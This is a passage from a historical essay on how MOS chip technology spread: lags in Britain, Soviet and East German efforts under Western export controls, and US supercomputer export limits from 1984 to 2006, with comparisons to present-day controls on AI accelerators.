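Lake doesn't name the circuit in the last row, but it must be the early type called p-MOS, since the other circuits on the list are bipolar.

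The lag for British-based firms did not shorten. It was about two years for single components, nearly three for bipolar circuits and about two again for MOS, though the MOS figure is weak evidence because it rests on one device. American firms, few of which sold in Britain in the 1950s, did get faster after that decade. A separate calculation gives the time it took for half of the firms that would ever sell a device in Britain to start selling it. This was 3.1 years for an early type of transistor from the 1950s, and about 3.6 years for both Fairchild's planar transistor and p-MOS. So MOS, which eventually spread further than any of the others, reached Britain no faster than they did.

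Licences helped British firms to keep up. Five British-based manufacturers held American licences dating from 1952, the year of Bell's symposium. Firms that first sold a device as licensees took 3.3 years on average to bring it to the British market, against 4.6 for firms that exported to Britain. The main American licensors averaged less than 3.2 years, so a licensee usually reached the market slightly after its licensor.

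Britain did not develop a strong industry, even though its lag held steady at two years. By 1971, 77 American firms had entered the British market, up from 10 in 1960, while the number of independent, wholly British manufacturers fell from 12 to 3. Lake blames the size of the home market. In 1973 the American market for MOS circuits was about 41 times as large as the British one, although the American economy was only about seven times as large. An American firm could therefore spread the cost of developing a chip over far more sales.

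Japan did better. Both countries could get the know-how, but Japan had more customers for its chips. According to *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*, a history from the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, Japanese electronics companies began the 1970s by importing American digital chips, bringing in the technology and forming partnerships with the makers. By the middle of the decade they were buying so many Japanese chips that imports from America had dropped sharply. They also had their own mass market in calculators and watches, with each company making one to two million chips a month in 1974.

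### Two years or forty-two

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, estimated how late 25 major technologies of the past two centuries reached 139 countries. Their average lag is 42 years, about twenty times Lake's figure. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that the transistor spread twenty times as fast as a normal technology.

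Lake's lag is the gap between two recorded dates, those of the first sale in America and of the first sales in Britain. Comin and Mestieri work backwards from how much each country uses a technology. When they plot use against time, for example telephone lines relative to national income, the curves for different countries have much the same shape but sit further left or right, and higher or lower. The sideways shift gives the lag and the vertical shift gives the intensity of use. In their model a technology invented in year τ keeps improving, and at time t a country uses the versions that appeared between

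τ and t − D

where D is the lag. If D is ten years, the newest version in use there is ten years old.

The samples differ even more than the methods. Britain was a rich country where American chip companies had factories, while the 139 countries include many poor ones. The long lags in that larger sample are about ten times the short ones. A firm that already sold one kind of transistor could start selling the next with modest extra work, whereas a telephone system takes decades to build. Many of the 25 technologies also date from the nineteenth century, and lags have shrunk since then, especially in the countries that used to be slowest.

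Neither figure is a good forecast of when a country will be able to make accelerators, because Lake counted firms that sold a device in Britain, including some that only imported it, and Comin and Mestieri measured use.

Their other main finding, which may be more helpful, is that technologies now reach poor countries sooner, but the gap in how intensively countries use them has widened. On average, countries outside the West use a technology about half as intensively as Western ones. Britain, which started early with MOS but had a small market, was a mild example of this. Accelerators could follow the same pattern. If nearly every country had some but two or three countries had most of them, counting the countries that had accelerators would greatly overstate how widely the technology had spread.

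### How much of the speed came from policy

Governments had a lot to do with how fast the transistor spread. A US government lawsuit pushed AT&T towards cheap licences, and the decree that settled it made licensing compulsory and kept AT&T out of the market. Military buyers wanted more than one supplier. Until 1984 American law gave chip layouts no specific protection, so a competitor could photograph a chip and copy it.

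The case that policy drove the spread is weaker after about 1960. The AT&T decree did not bind Fairchild or Texas Instruments, yet both licensed their integrated-circuit technology to manufacturers in Britain. Lake suggests that licensing let companies earn income from technology that they expected competitors to copy anyway. Royalties were often between 3 and 8 per cent of sales, and by the late 1960s it had become very hard to stop competitors from imitating a patented product within six months.

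Policy probably mattered most at the start, when AT&T held the main patents and knew the most about manufacturing. Once dozens of firms had the basic skills, competition would have spread MOS quickly with or without the decree. Nobody has estimated how many more years the spread would have taken if AT&T had kept the transistor to itself in 1952.

### What accelerator makers do instead

Nvidia sells finished accelerators but keeps the designs. It pays a contract manufacturer to make the chips, but that manufacturer has no right to sell them itself, and no other company offers an interchangeable version. Google designed its TPUs for its own data centres, and for years outsiders could use them only by renting time. Neither company runs anything like Bell's symposium, and neither has much reason to. AT&T made its money from telephone calls and gained from better transistors no matter who made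 them, whereas Nvidia makes its money by selling chips.

Software makes it harder to replace Nvidia's chips with another company's. Programmers write for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, a set of programming tools that Nvidia released in 2007 and supports only on its own hardware. A customer who switches has to convert the code that depends on CUDA and then tune it again for speed. Buyers of second-source chips in the 1970s did not have this problem, because those chips plugged into the same socket and ran the same programs. Popular AI frameworks such as PyTorch reduce the difficulty because they can run on several makers' chips, and AI models can now do much of the conversion.

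A competitor doesn't need Nvidia's permission to design a different accelerator. Nobody owns matrix multiplication, and AMD, Google and Amazon have all designed chips that do it well. Engineers also still change jobs. For example, Jonathan Ross, who worked on Google's first TPU, left to co-found the accelerator company Groq in 2016. Designs are therefore easier to obtain than the lack of licences suggests.

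Manufacturing capacity is much harder to get. A company that left Bell's symposium with a licence could set up its own production line, but a company with a good accelerator design today must book production at one of the few factories that can make it. In that respect, accelerators resemble the telephone equipment of 1956 more than the transistor of 1952. Free patents did nothing for telephone equipment because AT&T still controlled the customers, and an order opening Nvidia's patents would probably do little for a company with nowhere to make its chips.

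The US government also now restricts who may buy advanced accelerators and the machines for making them, whereas in the 1950s it pressed the owner of the key technology to share it. Lake's figure of two years is for a friendly country with licences, American factories on its soil and an established industry. For a country without these advantages, two years looks more like the shortest plausible wait than the likely one.

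## Soviet microelectronics under Western export controls

The Soviet Union had none of the advantages that helped Britain get MOS circuits within about two years. No American chip company had a factory there, Soviet engineers could not attend Bell's symposium, and from 1950 Western governments worked together to keep advanced electronics out. The Soviet government wanted chips badly, above all for weapons, and spent heavily to get them. The Soviet case is therefore the closest thing in the MOSFET's history to a test of whether a determined state can obtain chips that other states refuse to sell it.

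### What CoCom restricted

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, began work on 1 January 1950. By 1953 its members were the United States, Canada, Japan and most of Western Europe. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes CoCom as having no treaty and probably no written agreement. Members decided by unanimous vote what to restrict, and each government then applied the rules to its own companies. CoCom had no power to punish a member that ignored them.

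CoCom kept separate lists for weapons, for nuclear materials, and for industrial goods with both civilian and military uses. Most disputes were over the industrial list, which included computers, chips and chipmaking equipment. Companies needed CoCom's permission to sell the most sensitive of these goods to a communist country. For others, CoCom limited the quantity or required the seller's government to monitor how the buyer used them.

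The embargo had legal gaps from the start. CoCom's members met in Paris every week to consider exceptions, and the value of the sales they approved rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The United States had the strictest rules but made about half of the requests, probably because American companies led the world in computers. Sweden, Switzerland and Austria never joined. CoCom closed in 1994, but US limits on supercomputer exports continued.

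### Zelenograd and the decision to copy

In the early 1960s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev backed the building of Zelenograd, a new city near Moscow with research institutes and factories devoted to microelectronics. Asia Times (2022) traces the proposal for the city to Alfred Sarant and Joel Barr, American engineers who had worked on secret radar projects, belonged to the Rosenberg spy ring and fled before the police could arrest them. Malashevich and Malashevich (2011), in *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics*, judge that Zelenograd's first products matched world standards and that the lag began afterwards.

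Around the time of Khrushchev's decision, the Soviet semiconductor expert Boris Malin returned from a year of study in Pennsylvania with a Texas Instruments integrated circuit in his luggage. According to CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025), Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of Soviet microelectronics, examined the chip under a microscope and had his engineers copy it.

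Copying a chip already on sale in the West gave the Soviets a design that worked, and a computer that behaved like IBM's could run IBM's software. In 1967 the Soviet government decided to base its main family of computers on IBM's System/360. The CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) reports that the Soviets took longer to copy the machines than IBM had taken to develop them. The Soviet computer industry was also small, making about 800 computers in 1970 while American companies made about 16,000, according to the CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971).

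MOS technology reached the Soviet Union late. CPU Shack's *The History of Angstrem Memory IC's in the USSR* (2022) credits Angstrem, a Zelenograd enterprise, with the first Soviet MOSFET in 1966, seven years after Bell's, and the first Soviet CMOS chip in 1971, eight years after Wanlass invented CMOS. Secrecy can't explain the MOSFET delay, since Bell had made the design public and RCA copied it within a year. Soviet managers may have thought the MOSFET unimportant, as many American managers did.

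### A shopping list for the KGB

In 1981 a KGB officer whom French intelligence called Farewell gave the West detailed documents on how the Soviet Union acquired foreign technology. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a US government white paper, contains much of what Western governments learned about the effort. The paper has no named author, but Robert Gates, then the CIA's head of analysis, hinted in a covering letter that his agency had written it.

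Under one of two Soviet programmes, weapons designers sent requests for Western equipment and documents to the Military Industrial Commission, which passed them to the KGB, military intelligence and other collectors. The commission had about half a billion roubles a year for this, or roughly $1.4 billion in purchasing power. It set aside up to 4.5 million roubles for an American machine that tested memory chips. The collectors got the machine, and engineers saved several hundred person-years of work by using it to design a Soviet version.

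The foreign trade ministry and the intelligence services ran the other programme, which bought large amounts of production equipment through middlemen. Between the early 1970s and the early 1980s the Soviets acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chip-making equipment, enough to cover every stage of production. Trading companies also shipped finished chips to the Soviet bloc, perhaps as many as 100 million a year.

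The best-known middleman was Richard Mueller, a West German who at one point had more than 75 front companies. In late 1983 he tried to send seven American VAX computers, useful for designing chips, to the Soviets through South Africa. Swedish and West German officials seized most of the shipment, but some got through, according to *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987), by a National Academies expert panel on export controls. The Insider reports that front companies were most often registered in Austria, which was outside CoCom.

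The white paper traced most Soviet chips to Western originals. The KR580IK80A processor, for example, was a modified Intel 8080A, and its makers included Intel's part number in its name.

These figures may be too high. The National Academies panel warned that Soviet officials may have exaggerated their successes to impress their superiors, and the Pentagon, which published the white paper, had its own reasons to stress the threat. The collectors met only about a third of the commission's requests each year, which the white paper interpreted as a sign that controls and counter-espionage were having some effect.

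### How far behind Russia was in 1992

The best evidence of what all this achieved comes from Goodman and colleagues, whose Russian co-authors included computer specialists from Russia's nuclear weapons programme and its Academy of Sciences. When they met in December 1992, Russian industry still could not reliably mass-produce chips with features smaller than 1.5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), which limited it to about 30,000 transistors per chip. It had not made a single-chip processor as complex as Intel's 386. Western factories were by then putting well over a million transistors on a chip.

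The gap in years depends on which of these facts one compares with Intel's history.

| Measure | Russia in 1992 | Intel equivalent | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | about 30,000 | 8086, released in 1978 | about 14 |
| Smallest features | 1.5 microns | 286, released in 1982 | about 10 |
| Processor complexity | below the 386 | 386, released in 1985 | at least 7 |

The first two rows differ because Intel got far more out of the same feature size. Its 286 had 134,000 transistors, over four times as many as a Russian chip with equally fine features. The likeliest reason is yield, the share of chips on a silicon wafer that work. If defects fall on the wafer at random, the yield is roughly

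Y = e^(−AD)

where A is the area of the chip and D is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. Suppose that a factory gets half of its 30,000-transistor chips to work. The 386 had 275,000 transistors, about nine times as many, so at the same density it would take up nine times the area. Its yield would be 0.5⁹, or about one working chip in 500. The factory could make a few 386s to show to a minister, but it could not make them at a price that anyone would want to pay.

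The CIA reported that Soviet plants had low yields on 64-kilobit memory chips, and very low yields hampered Angstrem when it tried to manufacture a later chip. According to CPU Shack, developing a process that turns out large numbers of reliable chips is hard compared with making a small batch of good ones.

Most Western estimates of the gap from the 1980s had been smaller. The white paper put the gap in microelectronics at four to six years, down from ten to twelve in the mid-1970s. In 1987 the CIA thought the United States was at least three to four years ahead in series production, and it expected the Soviets to have chips comparable to Western 32-bit processors, the class that includes the 386, by 1990. The National Academies panel, however, put the gap at five to ten years for most technologies with both civilian and military uses and saw no sign that it was closing.

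The panel's estimate turned out to be closer. The lower estimates partly reflect a looser standard, since a country can begin producing a chip years before it can make the chip reliably in bulk. The Soviet economy was also collapsing by 1992, and orders and funding for advanced computers had dropped sharply, so some of the gap had opened only recently.

### East Germany's megabit chip

East Germany tried hardest of all the Soviet allies to catch up. In 1977 its leaders learned that the country was up to nine years behind in microelectronics, and they responded with industrial espionage and billions of marks for research (Marotz, 2014, *On the way to world class*, DDR Museum, Berlin). Its machine-tool makers, which earned much of the country's Western currency, were losing sales because their electronics were out of date.

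In 1986 the East German government ordered a research centre in Dresden to develop a one-megabit memory chip with the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena. The developers presented it to the country's leader, Erich Honecker, on 12 September 1988. According to the Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's catalogue entry *Speicherbaustein U61000C*, some of the staff had swapped the original chip for a similar one shortly before the ceremony, and one of them kept the original.

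When the Dresden centre made its one-megabit chip, two years before East Germany ceased to exist, Toshiba had been mass-producing its own for two years and a four-megabit chip was in development. Dresden made its chip only in small quantities, and each one cost about a hundred times as much as a Western chip.

East Germany was only two years behind Japan, judging by the date of its prototype. Lake found the same average lag for MOS circuits in Britain, but the British chips were on sale at prices customers would pay. A forecaster who tracked only the first working chips would have thought the embargo had failed.

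The rest of the East German industry did grow. Semiconductor output rose by almost 800 per cent in eight years, according to *Globalisation, microelectronics, and the demise of the GDR*, a review of three histories of East German technology. But other countries' industries grew faster, and East Germany's share of the world microelectronics market halved during the 1980s, to 0.4 per cent. The industry remained seven or eight years behind the American one.

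Espionage probably helped. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) studied the information that East German informants in the West sent home between 1970 and 1989. They estimate that without it, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. Most of the benefit came from a few very good pieces of information. According to ITIF (2020), an earlier version of the study put the gain in electronics at 41 per cent. The historian Jonathan Zatlin is more sceptical. In *Out of Sight*, he follows one of East Germany's most capable technology spies and finds that the secret police wasted a great deal of time and money on him.

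Even if the higher estimates are right, stealing had a drawback. In an article that OODA Loop excerpted, Meyersson pointed out that more espionage went with fewer patent applications, a sign that it was displacing the country's own research. He described espionage as "a way to keep up" but not a way to lead.

### Why the industry lagged

Historians and intelligence analysts have blamed the Soviet lag on Western export controls, central planning, poor materials and equipment, and the policy of copying. These explanations overlap, but each predicts something slightly different.

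If export controls were the main cause, the gap should have narrowed whenever Western equipment got through. By the white paper's figures, it did narrow between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. The CIA also cited an estimate that Soviet chip plants would have produced more than ten times as much in the same floor space with American equipment and processes. But the Soviets already had thousands of Western machines by then, so they must have lacked something else as well. The end of CoCom did not close the gap. Russia's chip industry still lagged behind its peers in 2022, as Asia Times noted, though the economic collapse of the 1990s and later sanctions also held it back.

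There is plenty of evidence that central planning caused trouble even where no embargo applied. The CIA found that 30 ministries had a part in developing and making personal computers. Factory managers earned their bonuses by meeting output targets on time, so they avoided changing their products. Their domestic suppliers often delivered late, and the supplies were usually of poor quality. The armed forces did better because they had first claim on everything and were willing to put prototype chips into weapons.

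The historian Olaf Klenke, whose book is one of the three in the review, objects that the Soviet bloc also had central planning in the 1950s and 1960s, when it did well in nuclear and space technology. Planning alone therefore can't explain why the bloc fell behind later. He puts more weight on its isolation from a world economy in which companies increasingly developed products for many countries at once. Britain's experience partly supports him, since its chip makers also suffered from a small market, though they faced neither central planning nor an embargo. But planning may suit rockets better than chips. A government can build a rocket by concentrating resources on one goal, whereas a chip industry has to change its products every few years and relies on many specialised suppliers.

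Poor materials and equipment should lead to good samples but low yields, because a laboratory can select the best materials for a few chips and a factory cannot do the same for mass production. This matches what happened at Angstrem and in Dresden. But the poor materials and equipment were more a result of the first two causes than a separate one, since planning made domestic supplies unreliable and export controls limited foreign ones.

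The policy of copying set a minimum lag. The CIA estimated that the Soviets needed at least three years to adapt an American chip and reach pilot production. The white paper predicted that copying would take longer as chips became more complex, because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and then master the processing steps. But copying accounts for less than half of a seven-year gap, and Japan had also started with foreign technology.

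Japanese companies had licences and American partners who could explain how to make the chips, while Soviet engineers often had only the finished chip. Under a microscope they could see how its parts fitted together, but not how its makers had kept the furnaces clean. Fairchild's researchers needed years to find the sodium in their own transistors, and they could not have traced it to a tungsten filament by examining a competitor's good chip. The National Academies panel thought copying dense chips was generally unproductive for much the same reason. It noted that even American companies setting up plants abroad, with full access to their own equipment and process details, needed considerable time to reproduce a product in quantity.

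The Soviet decision to copy may have been partly a response to the embargo. In the history thesis *Minding the Gap*, Cappiello (2010) argues that changes in Western controls during the 1960s led to changes in Soviet technology policy. This makes it even harder to separate the effects of the embargo from those of central planning. No other centrally planned country had both a large chip industry and free access to Western equipment, so there is no good comparison. Most plausibly, planning and isolation kept yields low, and the embargo kept out the people who could have helped raise them. This is one reason to be careful about applying the Soviet record to China, whose chip makers have a huge home market and compete with one another.

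The Soviet Union obtained finished chips far more easily than the ability to make them. The National Academies panel concluded that the loss of a few units of most products had little military significance. It was more worried about what it called keystone equipment, machines that let a country produce large quantities of something else. Its example was the precision grinders for ball bearings that the Soviets had bought legally.

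Smugglers could supply the relatively few finished chips that a missile programme needs, but to put computers in every factory and office, the Soviet Union needed an industry that could make good chips cheaply, which it never had. Training an advanced AI model takes tens of thousands of accelerators, far fewer than the 100 million chips a year that may have reached the Soviet bloc. But those chips were mostly cheap parts sold by dozens of companies, whereas an accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars and comes from one of a few suppliers.

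## US limits on supercomputer exports, 1984 to 2006

From the 1980s to the 2000s the United States tried to keep the fastest computers away from countries that might use them to design weapons. For most of that time, a company needed a licence to sell certain countries any computer faster than a set limit. Meanwhile the microprocessors in ordinary computers, which are made of MOS transistors, became fast enough to build supercomputers from, and officials raised the limit almost a thousandfold in ten years. This is the episode in the MOSFET's history most like today's controls on accelerators, because the government was trying to control computing power itself.

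### From a list of names to a speed limit

Until the mid-1980s, American companies needed government approval to sell nearly any computer to a communist country. Personal computers made this unworkable. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), the Stanford study behind the later limits, recounts that manufacturers around the world were making them by the million. In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on exports of models such as the IBM PC-XT. Supercomputers were still few and nearly all American, but Japanese companies had begun to compete, so in 1984 the American and Japanese governments agreed to control supercomputer exports jointly.

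For the first seven years of the controls, officials worked from a list of the ten or so fastest machines. They did not publish the terms, and manufacturers complained that licensing decisions seemed arbitrary. A buyer might have to accept round-the-clock surveillance of the computer, software that audited its use, and limits on who had access to it. India's weather bureau got a Cray X-MP in 1986 on terms that barred the country's other scientists from using it. These restrictions and the price of foreign machines helped persuade Indian institutes to build their own supercomputers, including the PARAM.

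A list of names goes out of date whenever someone launches a faster computer. In 1991 the two governments replaced it with a limit of 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, which the United States wrote into its regulations in 1992. CoCom had adopted the measure in 1990. For a single processor, the rating is

MTOPS = R × (1/3 + W/96)

where R is the most operations the processor can do in a second, in millions, and W is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A processor that does 100 million operations a second on 64-bit numbers rates 100 MTOPS, and one that does the same on 32-bit numbers rates 67. For a computer with several processors, the formula combines their ratings.

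An official could work out the rating from a specification sheet without running any software, which was its main attraction. But computers with the same rating could differ greatly in usefulness, because the formula ignored memory size and took little account of how quickly a machine's processors could exchange data.

### A thousandfold in ten years

The new limit soon affected makers of workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers used. When Bill Clinton visited the workstation company Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the limit. American officials wanted 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan objected, and from February 1994 the limit was 1,500 MTOPS.

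In January 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to Western Europe, Japan and other close allies needed no licence. Exports to the second tier, which included South America and much of Asia and Central Europe, needed one only for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. The third tier had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Civilian buyers there could have up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, but the limit was 2,000 for buyers involved with the military or with weapons of mass destruction. The fourth tier, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea, could buy essentially nothing. The seller had to decide whether a customer in China was civilian, which can be hard to tell without intelligence that only a government has.

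*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, lists the later changes. In the table, the limits from 1996 onwards apply to civilian buyers in the third tier, and the dates from 1999 onwards are announcement dates. The separate military limit ended in 2000.

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Multiple of previous limit |
|---|---|---|
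| 1992 | 195 | – |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

Between January 1996 and January 2002 the limit rose from 7,000 to 190,000, which gives

doubling time = 72 months × ln 2 / ln(190,000 / 7,000) ≈ 15 months

Until August 2000, the limit doubled about every 27 months, a little more slowly than the number of transistors on a chip did. Over the next 16 months it rose almost sevenfold, doubling about every six months.

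Ordinary computers caught up with the earlier limits. By 2004 most new desktops rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so an average office computer performed at about the 1996 limit for a Chinese university.

### Which computers a government could control

The Commerce and Defense departments commissioned the Stanford study in 1995 to help them decide where to set the limit, and gave the researchers about three months. Goodman and colleagues reasoned that controls made sense only if some important military work needed fast computers, a hostile country was capable of that work, and it was possible to keep the computers from that country.

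This gave them a range for the limit. The bottom was the speed of the fastest computer whose spread nobody could control, since a lower limit would burden sellers without stopping buyers. The top was the speed of the slowest computer that could do the military work worth protecting. The bottom rises as mass-market computers improve, while the top for any given task tends to fall because programmers find ways to do it with less arithmetic. Once the bottom passes the top, export controls can't protect that task. The study concluded that this had already happened for designing a nuclear weapon that would explode, though not for more refined nuclear work. The designers of the F-22, then America's most advanced fighter, had used a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS, about a seventh of the limit the government chose in 1996.

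To find the bottom of the range, the study looked at how computers were built and sold. The traditional Cray supercomputer was at one extreme. It used fast bipolar chips made in small numbers, cost millions of dollars, and needed special cooling and power supplies. Cray sold it directly, and the engineers who serviced it had some idea of how its owner used it.

The Silicon Graphics Challenge was much harder to keep track of. It used standard MOS microprocessors and could run for years with little help from its maker. Dealers sold many of the machines, and customers had installed several thousand. In 1994 one model cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with eighteen. An owner could turn the small version into a large one by switching it off and adding processor boards. Silicon Graphics was confident that it knew where nearly all its machines were, but it could not know how many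 processors each one now had.

According to the study, price affected control because a university or a single corporate department could buy a computer for less than about half a million dollars out of its own budget, so many more organisations became possible owners. Age mattered because owners resell old machines, and one supercomputer maker said customers removed half of its systems within four years. The study acknowledged that one year might be more realistic than its two-year rule for some models, since 70 to 90 per cent of a workstation's lifetime sales could fall within the first two years.

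In their 1992 paper with Russian specialists, Goodman and colleagues explained that a computer's custom parts are easier to control than its standard ones because companies make fewer of them and sell them through fewer channels, and buyers can't easily substitute other parts. Their example was the iPSC/860, an Intel parallel computer with ordinary microprocessors, memory and disks. It used special chips to carry messages between the processors, and those chips would have been the hardest hardware for an outsider to obtain.

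By 1995, supercomputer makers were increasingly building with standard workstation chips, as Cray did in its T3D. A new high-performance microprocessor cost billions of dollars to develop and manufacture, and only personal computers and workstations sold in large enough numbers to pay for it. Mass demand for MOS chips made supercomputers cheaper but also harder to control.

The study put the bottom of the range at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. It forecast that the bottom would rise to about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to more than 16,000 before the end of the decade, which meant that a 7,000 limit would become unenforceable by 1997. For the top, the study asked American military engineers for the slowest computer they could manage with. One cluster of military uses began at about 7,000 MTOPS and another at about 10,000. The government's limit of 7,000 for civilian buyers fits this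 analysis well, because it was just below the first cluster and mass-market machines were about to reach it. Officials could not explain to GAO how they had arrived at the lower limit of 2,000 for military buyers.

GAO's complaint that the study offered no proof that these computers were uncontrollable was fair, but the study's forecast about the technology was roughly right. In August 2000 the government expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months. It is harder to establish whether a hostile country could have bought a 7,000 MTOPS machine in 1997 if the United States had refused to sell it one.

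### Computers at weapons institutes

The relaxed rules soon led to two embarrassments. In the first, IBM's subsidiary for Eastern Europe and Asia illegally sent 17 computers (16 according to McLoughlin and Fergusson) to Arzamas-16, the closed city where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb and Russia still did nuclear weapons research. The United States had refused several Russian requests for computers for nuclear work. The subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. The American government wanted the computers back, but after two years of negotiation Russia agreed only to move them to a new commercial computing centre in the same city. The head of computational mathematics at Arzamas-16 was one of the Russians who co-wrote the 1992 paper, which suggested that the West could ease its controls if Russia proved a trustworthy partner.

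The other case began in 1997, when a Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems allegedly sold a computer without a licence to the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, a weapons research centre run by the Chinese army. The machine was back in the United States by the end of November. The Stanford study had warned that a manufacturer selling through dealers may not know who ends up with its product.

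Most of the trade was legal. Between January 1996 and September 1997, companies exported 77 high-performance computers to China and 19 to India without individual licences. The number of licences approved for all countries fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. The government had to rely on sellers' records, which were poor; one company gave the purpose of several overseas sales as "resale".

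Congress tightened the rules in November 1997. Exporters now had to give the government ten days' notice before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country, and officials had to visit each machine after delivery. Before then, embassy staff had made only 20 such visits worldwide in three years, and special teams from Washington had made another 19 in 1997. China did not allow any visits until it signed an agreement in 1998.

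In 1999 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published the declassified version of its report on how American technology was reaching China. Most of the attention went to satellites and rockets, but the report also covered computers. The committee found that Chinese buyers had evaded export rules that American officials enforced poorly, and were linking weaker computers together to gain speed. Chinese private companies were hard to tell apart from state ones, so a computer sold for civilian use could end up serving the army. Because China resisted inspections, the United States could not find out where the computers were or how they were used. The committee wanted China to accept open inspections or face lower export limits. The Clinton administration agreed that the computers should be for commercial use only, but said that no country would accept unannounced visits and that inspecting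 every site, whatever the owner's business or record, would be wasteful.

Inspectors never cleared their backlog. In January 2002 the official in charge of export enforcement told the U.S.-China Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, that there was a backlog of about 700 inspections in China. Some were for computers that had since become too slow to be worth controlling. But the Chinese authorities, who set the schedule, had also denied access to advanced machines with possible military uses. The visits that did take place could prove little. According to staff at the US weapons laboratories, it is easy to hide what a computer is doing, and the visiting officials had no training in computers.

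These failures show that the government could not keep track of the machines, but not how many were diverted. The diversions to Arzamas-16 and Changsha are the only two described in any detail. GAO also asked whether anyone had secretly upgraded an American computer past the limit, which the Stanford study had warned about, and the agencies had no evidence that anyone had.

### Clusters

An export limit on single computers does not stop a buyer from networking slower ones into a cluster, like the IBM workstations that replaced a Cray in the early 1990s. In December 2000 GAO called the control system ineffective, mainly for this reason. A Commerce Department advisory committee had reported in May 1999 that people were building clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory confirmed the figure in February 2000. In August 2000 the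 limit for a single machine was 28,000 MTOPS, while about twenty of the fastest mass-market processors then on sale had a combined theoretical performance of 70,000 MTOPS.

Third-tier countries already had the parts to build clusters. GAO printed a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India. Another Indian facility, which the Commerce Department had listed among organisations that might divert purchases to weapons programmes, was advertising its own cluster design. Officials at Los Alamos, a US weapons laboratory, said that people in many countries, including China and India, knew how to build clusters.

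The Stanford study had considered clusters in 1995 and decided against basing the limit on them. It agreed that they were uncontrollable but thought them poor substitutes for a real supercomputer. The networks that joined workstations were ten to a hundred times slower than the connections inside a supercomputer, and processors working on one problem often have to wait for each other's results. Even with a perfect network, some of the work can't be divided. If a fraction p of a job can be shared among n computers, the job runs

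1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

times as fast as it does on one. With p at 0.9, sixteen computers are only 6.4 times as fast as one, and no number of computers can be more than ten times as fast. The MTOPS rating gives no hint of this.

Clusters did well at image analysis and at jobs that repeat one calculation on many sets of data, because the computers rarely need to communicate. They did badly at forecasting weather. In most of the tests available in 1995, adding computers made a cluster faster up to a total of eight or twelve, but helped little beyond that.

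Networks and software improved over the next five years, but a cluster could still be difficult to run. The Los Alamos officials stressed that running one was harder than building it. A supercomputer came with software that scheduled hundreds of jobs and moved data in and out of storage, whereas the owners of a home-made cluster had to do much of this by hand. The Defense Department concluded in an October 2001 analysis that a cluster was not equal to a single machine, while the State Department argued the next year that clustering had made fast computers impossible to control. The two departments were answering slightly different questions. A determined weapons laboratory could get the computing power it needed from a cluster, but it would need more time and skilled labour to use it.

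In 2000, GAO said that clusters made the limit on single machines pointless. In 2002, it objected to raising that limit because countries of concern would no longer have to struggle with clusters. These points can both be true if export controls are meant to raise a rival's costs, as the Stanford study saw them. But if the limit was meant to keep a rival below a certain computing speed, it had failed.

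### Who else was selling

The best evidence in favour of the controls comes from GAO's review of the world market in 1998. American companies and their subsidiaries dominated sales abroad. Of the three Japanese companies that competed with them worldwide, two said they had sold nothing to the third tier, and the other did not provide usable figures. A German company had made several sales there, and a British one had never sold outside the European Union. Japan, Germany and Britain all had export controls much like the American ones.

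Third-tier countries were not close to making equivalent machines. An Energy Department official said that Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS. The department estimated that India's PARAM ran at about the same speed, though department staff were not allowed to test one. China's machines probably ran at around 2,500 MTOPS. China claimed to have built one that ran at 13,000, but American officials could not confirm this. GAO concluded that these countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without facing restrictions. It reached this conclusion a year after the date by which the Stanford study had predicted that machines of 7,000 MTOPS would be impossible to control.

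The Commerce Department replied that GAO was applying an outdated Cold War test by asking whether a foreign company made an equivalent computer. Commerce said this hardly mattered because markets had become so open that American computers would get through anyway. The argument had some merit, since a computer could go to Germany without a licence, and German officials said they did not enforce American rules on where it went next. But GAO could not establish whether computers were being re-exported this way. Commerce also argued that computing power was secondary for much military work, but when asked for the supporting research, it produced only the Stanford study.

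China and India also relied on American technology for the supercomputers they built, and India's PARAM ran on American microprocessors. The United States had little reason to worry about foreign supercomputer makers, but its own chip makers were supplying parts for the machines that replaced restricted American ones. In 2003 the government lifted export limits on general-purpose microprocessors for nearly all civilian buyers. Today's accelerator rules, by contrast, cover the chip as well as the machine around it.

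Stanford's 1998 follow-up took a middle position. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a summary from CISAC, the university's security research centre, describes hardware controls as still viable but "much weaker than in the past". It was becoming hard to find a vital military use that a hostile country would pursue effectively and that needed a computer whose export could be controlled.

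### Technical failure or commercial pressure

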